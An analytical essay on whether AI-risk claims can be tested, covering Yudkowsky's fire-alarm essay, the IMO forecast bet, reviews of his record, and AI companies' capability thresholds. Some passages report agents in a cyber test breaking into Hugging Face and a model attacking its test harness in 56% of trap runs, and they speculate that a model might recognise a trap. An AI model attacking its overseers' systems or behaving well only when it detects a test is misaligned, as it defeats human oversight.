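It's fair to ask people who call a technology dangerous to say in advance what evidence would change their minds. Yudkowsky has rarely done so for AI, and in 2017 he explained why he thought no sign of its approach would ever settle the argument. Companies and lawmakers couldn't wait for the argument to end, so they set thresholds of capability or computing power at which they would act.

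### Smoke and fire alarms

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) begins with a psychology experiment. (Artificial general intelligence usually means a machine that can do almost any intellectual work a person can.) In 1968, Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire while smoke seeped into the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing about it, even when the smoke made them cough. Students reacted 75% of the time when alone, but only 10% of the time when sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke.

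Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm solves this problem, although it is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door. Everybody hears it and knows that everybody else has too, so they can all leave without embarrassment.

He expected AI to show warning signs, but he didn't expect any one event to make people agree that it was time to act. Even inventors misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and he flew two years later. Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and he produced one three years later. Anyone outside the leading project knows even less. Researchers also tend to judge the distance to AGI by how hard their own work feels, which is a poor guide because work at the frontier always feels hard.

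Milestones don't settle the matter either. Suppose experts name ten feats that they think require general intelligence, and they are wrong about three. Engineers will probably achieve those three first, because they are easier than the experts thought. The first successes will then mostly show that those feats didn't require general intelligence. Yudkowsky thought this had happened with chess. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 with methods that were of little use for anything else.

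This is a good defence of people who say, after a machine does something impressive, that the task didn't require real intelligence, but it is also an excuse that anyone can use after every success. Yudkowsky suggested checking whether the method works on other problems. He was more impressed by AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, because its techniques were fairly general. Language models do much better still on this test.

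Yudkowsky criticized experts who were sure that AGI was far off. He once asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them named a robot that could put away the dishes without breaking any, and a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can work out what a pronoun refers to. Programs scored 50 to 60% at the time, and within months a new method reached about 70%. Yudkowsky concluded that most of the panel had no model of future progress. If they could rule things out for ten years, he wrote, they should have had weaker predictions about the next two years ready.

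If Yudkowsky's theory rules out a friendly superintelligence built with present methods, it ought to rule out something about the models those methods will produce in the next two years. He could reply that the end of a process is sometimes easier to predict than the path. A marble dropped into a bowl will come to rest at the bottom, whatever route it takes. But we can predict where the marble will stop because people have seen many marbles roll, and we have no such experience with superintelligence.

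Yudkowsky's essay explains why there is no agreed sign of when AGI will arrive, but that doesn't excuse the lack of tests for whether a given system is dangerous. A doctor may be unable to predict when a patient will have a heart attack but still know which results would show that the patient is at low risk. A test doesn't need everyone's agreement either. Yudkowsky could have said what would lower his own estimate, even if nobody else accepted it.

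The essay does make a prediction that could have failed, which is that no sign short of AGI itself would win general agreement. None has so far, though this was a fairly safe bet. He also made a riskier claim that has held up worse. He wrote that some leading scientists would believe AGI was close only once an AI seemed "pretty smart in interaction and conversation", and he equated this with AGI having already arrived. After ChatGPT came out, a reader commented that it seemed pretty smart in conversation and asked whether it was therefore AGI. Hardly anyone thought so, which suggests he was wrong to equate the two.

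### The Olympiad forecasts

In November 2021, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano looked for a disagreement that events would soon settle, and found one about AI performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual six-problem contest for school students. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022), Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI built before the contest could win gold in any year from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that one could solve the hardest problem, defined by a rule that usually picks problem 6. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of gold.

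In July 2025, Google and OpenAI each announced that an experimental language model had solved the same five of the six International Math Olympiad problems, just enough for gold. OpenAI's Alexander Wei, quoted in Willison's *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, said the company's model had worked in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet access, as the human contestants did. The forecast's terms were a little unclear, because Yudkowsky had once spoken of the ability existing "by the end of 2025". Christiano, in a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, preferred the stricter requirement that the AI be built before the contest. He later confirmed that the answer was yes.

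A common way to score such forecasts is to compare the probabilities each person gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave a 16% chance that an AI would win gold and Christiano gave 8%, so Yudkowsky gained log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit of credit. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained log₂(92 ÷ 84), or about an eighth of a bit. Taken literally, one bit means that a reader who had trusted them equally should now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. Christiano first wrote something like this, but then agreed that it would be reasonable to change one's mind much less, since neither of them had thought carefully about the question.

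The result is also stronger evidence of Christiano's caution than of Yudkowsky's foresight, because Yudkowsky still thought gold was unlikely. A commenter who put the chance at 30% beat Yudkowsky by almost as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano. Neither company's model solved problem 6, so that year's contest did not count against Christiano's 4% estimate.

Christiano wrote down beforehand how a gold medal would change his other beliefs, which is rarer and more useful than making a forecast alone. He might raise his chance of world-changing AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%, and his chance of a very abrupt takeoff from 30% to 50%, or by somewhat less if the hardest problems remained unsolved. An abrupt takeoff is one of the premises in the early case for danger, so the forecast is somewhat relevant to danger, but not to what goals machines will have. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*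 (2025) casts doubt on whether the result reveals much even about progress, because, by bad luck, the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, and the sixth was much harder than any it had solved.

The two men had also looked for an event that Yudkowsky considered very unlikely, so that he could take a comparable risk. They found no clean disagreement that would be settled "before the end of days", as Christiano put it. Yudkowsky did name events he thought were more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends, or somebody spending $10 trillion to train one model. Christiano was willing to bet on rapid growth but found it hard to write terms that would let Yudkowsky collect before the world ended.

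Their difficulty suggests Yudkowsky isn't simply avoiding tests, since he and Christiano differ most about a short period near the end. But it also means his confidence has to come from his arguments.

### Reviews of the record

*On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (Garfinkel, 2022) argues that people shouldn't give Yudkowsky's estimates of AI risk more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Two of its six examples were clear failures: the nanotechnology forecast and Yudkowsky's belief in 2001 that his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

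Garfinkel regarded the other examples as more disputable. They include Yudkowsky's confidence, in his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, that a small team with little computing power would set off an intelligence explosion. Asked how large a jump he meant, Yudkowsky suggested that economic output might plausibly grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week. Yudkowsky also remembers putting the chance of doom at roughly 50% in the early 2010s, which Garfinkel thought was far higher than his arguments then justified.

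Garfinkel called his examples "cherry-picked" and judged them himself. He thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. In a follow-up comment, he said he had formed a poor impression from reading old papers and mailing lists some years earlier, and had used the first examples that came to mind. He conceded that he hadn't properly supported his main claim and that he might drop one example, but he still thought Yudkowsky has a bias towards "dramatic and overconfident predictions".

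A list of failures can't show how often someone fails. If one forecaster gets 34 of 40 big predictions right and another gets only 10 right, a hostile reviewer could list six failures for either. Garfinkel's list is more informative only if its examples were the main beliefs that guided Yudkowsky's work at each stage. Garfinkel had meant to argue that they were, but gave up because he wasn't sure he could defend the claim.

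A critic replied that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for anyone who breaks new ground, and that people with cleaner records have mostly made no big claims. This is a good reason to read Yudkowsky's arguments. Garfinkel answered that being original is different from giving accurate odds, and that people deciding what to do need to know whether the risk is 5% or 99%. He seems right. Of Garfinkel's two clear examples, only the nanotechnology forecast was about danger, and it was wrong, while the other was about speed.

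*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) selects predictions by a better method. The reviewer searched one document, the roughly 700 pages of the debate and its follow-ups up to 2013, for every prediction on which strong evidence had since come in. For each, the reviewer asked whether Yudkowsky's or Hanson's readers would have been more surprised by events.

Five predictions were fairly easy to judge. Yudkowsky was right that Cyc, a huge database of facts entered by hand, was a dead end. So far he also looks right that AI will come before computer copies of human brains. Hanson was right that AI systems would be able to share what they had learned, that improvements in one project would help others, and that computing power would matter a lot. Yudkowsky had guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. The reviewer thought Hanson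 had probably done a little better overall.

With five questions, either Yudkowsky or Hanson had to win at least three, so the count alone means very little. The reviewer relied more on the importance of computing power, which few people would now dispute. Other questions were harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, became better at Go than any human without studying human games, as Yudkowsky might have hoped, but GPT-4 learned from an enormous amount of human writing, as Hanson might have hoped.

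Yudkowsky said he had argued in the debate that people have no special part of the brain for designing cars, and that GPT-3's general abilities had since proved him right. The reviewer searched the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" and couldn't find the argument, though Yudkowsky had made similar ones. He may have made it somewhere else or misremembered. Either way, he shouldn't get credit for it until someone finds the passage.

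These questions are mostly about how fast AI will progress and whether that progress will be concentrated in one project. They bear on danger indirectly, because a single AI is less likely to get a decisive lead if improvements spread easily. Even the final outcome might not settle the rest of the disagreement. A reader commenting on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* pointed out that Hanson's idea of a good future, in which AI might replace humans, could count as doom for Yudkowsky.

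Asking many people the same questions in advance avoids most selection problems. The website AI Digest did this for 2025, and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses the answers. The survey was partly meant to track whether AI ability is about to surge, with the risks that would bring, as AI takes over AI research. But it too asked about progress, because people can check that at the end of a year.

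### Turning criteria into thresholds

People respond to fire alarms partly because schools have drilled them since childhood. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay on fire alarms therefore suggested that people could perhaps choose some advance in AI, even a rather arbitrary one, and practise responding to it. Companies and legislatures try to do this with capability thresholds, by agreeing on a response before the ambiguous evidence arrives.

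Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out levels modelled on the safety rules for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes, with stricter precautions for more capable models. Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. In May 2025, it applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model needed those precautions, though it hadn't shown that the model did.

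OpenAI followed in December 2023 with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (OpenAI, 2023), which rated models Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) defined self-improvement in measurable terms. One sign of the Critical level is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for several months.

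Neither version of the framework has a comparable threshold for bad goals. OpenAI can measure what a model is able to do much more easily than what it would do if nobody could stop it. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025), only the cybersecurity threshold triggered safeguards against misalignment. That makes some sense, since a model with bad goals would need to break into computers to escape, but the threshold doesn't measure the goals themselves.

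The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses a number instead. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train it. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the European Commission may change the number. A common rule of thumb for estimating the number is

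operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

where the parameters are the adjustable numbers in the network and the tokens are the words, or pieces of words, in its training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is just under the limit. With 18 trillion tokens it would be over. Nobody thinks that a model suddenly becomes dangerous between the two. The advantage of the number is that a developer can calculate it before training begins.

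The disadvantage of a fixed computing limit is that the same amount of computing produces more ability every year. If better methods halve the operations needed for a given ability each year, in three years a model just under the limit will match one that would need eight times the limit today. The rule would loosen without anyone amending it. It would also fail completely if Yudkowsky was right in 2008 that algorithms matter far more than hardware. The review of the Hanson debate notes that Yudkowsky's later call for a ban on large computing clusters seems inconsistent with that belief.

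The number mainly determines which developers have to do further work. METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a sample document for an imaginary developer, shows what that work involves. It draws mainly on the EU's code of practice and has sections on identifying risks, analysing them and deciding which to accept.

### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI has defined Critical ability in cybersecurity in nearly the same words since 2023. A model qualifies if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. It also qualifies if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target.

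On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached this level. It paused work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security rules. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, it gave two reasons for tightening its safeguards: the evidence about Astra, and the fact that agents running one of its cyber tests had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved in the break-in.

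On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) declared Astra the company's first Critical model. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and used them to run commands on the computer running it. It also went from an ordinary user's permissions to full control of a well-protected operating system. The evidence OpenAI describes falls a little short of the "many" critical systems in its definition, so the company seems to have applied that definition strictly.

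The release began two days later. Ordinary users got a version that refuses advanced cyber requests, and a small group of testers got access to the restricted capabilities. The table compares this release with the rules OpenAI had written for itself.

| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework | What OpenAI did in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developing a Critical model | Stop, unless safeguards bring the risk down to High | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Paused some of the work, wrote new requirements, and restarted its large training run on 28 August |
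| Releasing it | Only if safeguards bring the risk down to Medium | Only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Released it with its cyber abilities restricted |

Under the 2023 rules, as *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* summarises them, a Critical rating meant that the company should stop training and ideally return to an earlier version. OpenAI did less in 2026. It paused some training for two weeks, continued smaller work under tighter controls, and restarted the large run four days before it officially rated Astra Critical. This probably fits the 2025 wording, since OpenAI had by then specified its safeguards, but OpenAI itself wrote that wording and decided that the safeguards were adequate.

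Astra refused 91.5% of the time in OpenAI's tests of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone made 20 independent attempts and there were no other safeguards, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. OpenAI also has separate programs that watch for misuse across a user's conversations. So "sufficiently minimize" is a judgement about several imperfect layers of protection, and outsiders can't easily check it.

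OpenAI also set traps that gave the models a chance to attack the systems around a test instead of doing the test. The predecessor tried this in 56% of runs and Astra never did. That is encouraging, though a model that recognised the trap would have produced the same result.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 around published safety plans and regular risk reports, and dropped its unconditional promise to pause. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

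The old promise to pause would have hurt Anthropic most when rivals were close behind. Under the new rule, Anthropic can continue in that situation. Several companies now sell models of similar ability, so the condition for a pause may seldom hold. Anthropic changed the rule without ever having publicly said that the old policy required it to stop, so there is no case in which it faced that requirement and backed out.

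There is a serious argument for a careful company to continue developing AI, because the world may be no safer if it stops and careless companies don't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the careful company has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and each of its two rivals has a 6% chance. If the careful company stops, the chance that at least one rival causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%. If it continues, the chance that at least one of the three does is 1 − 0.94² × 0.98, or 13.4%. Continuing therefore makes the world safer only if it also makes the rivals safer, for example through shared research or better industry standards. In this example, it would have to reduce each rival's chance from 6% to about 5%.

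That may well be possible, but someone has to show it. "The others will do it anyway" isn't enough, because a company that carries on adds its own risk to theirs.

### Whose goalposts

OpenAI had already loosened its rules in 2025 by removing persuasion from its safety framework, as Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). The 2023 version had counted a model as Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI's reason for the change was that persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) called this argument "entirely unpersuasive" and added that o3, one of OpenAI's own models, had recommended restoring persuasion at least as a research category. OpenAI had by then rated some of its models Medium for persuasion, one level below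 the rating that would have blocked their release under its rules. Dropping the test as its models got closer to failing it raises the question of whether OpenAI wanted to avoid that result, though there is no evidence that this was its motive.

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025), OpenAI also said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change publicly and to stay more protective than the competitor. Anthropic's change ten months later followed similar reasoning.

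Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu accuse people like Yudkowsky of rewriting their theory so that AI still counts as dangerous. Most of the companies' revisions to their policies had the opposite effect, letting them keep building or releasing models. Yudkowsky wrote none of these policies, and he was already calling for a worldwide halt when the first of them came out. The revisions are therefore not evidence that he changed his criteria. He also can't take credit for the Critical cyber threshold, which OpenAI fixed in 2023 and kept when a model reached it.

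Anthropic is a harder case because its leaders do warn that AI could be catastrophic. In February 2026 they changed what they would do about a dangerous model but kept their view of what would make one dangerous. They could therefore be accused of inconsistency rather than of protecting a theory.

The companies' thresholds could still provide the tests that Barnett and colleagues want. Suppose a company reached OpenAI's Critical level of self-improvement and stayed there for years while its rivals kept pace and people stayed in control. That would be strong evidence against a runaway intelligence explosion, if those who expect one had accepted the threshold beforehand. Yudkowsky could say now whether he accepts it and, if not, what figure he would use instead.
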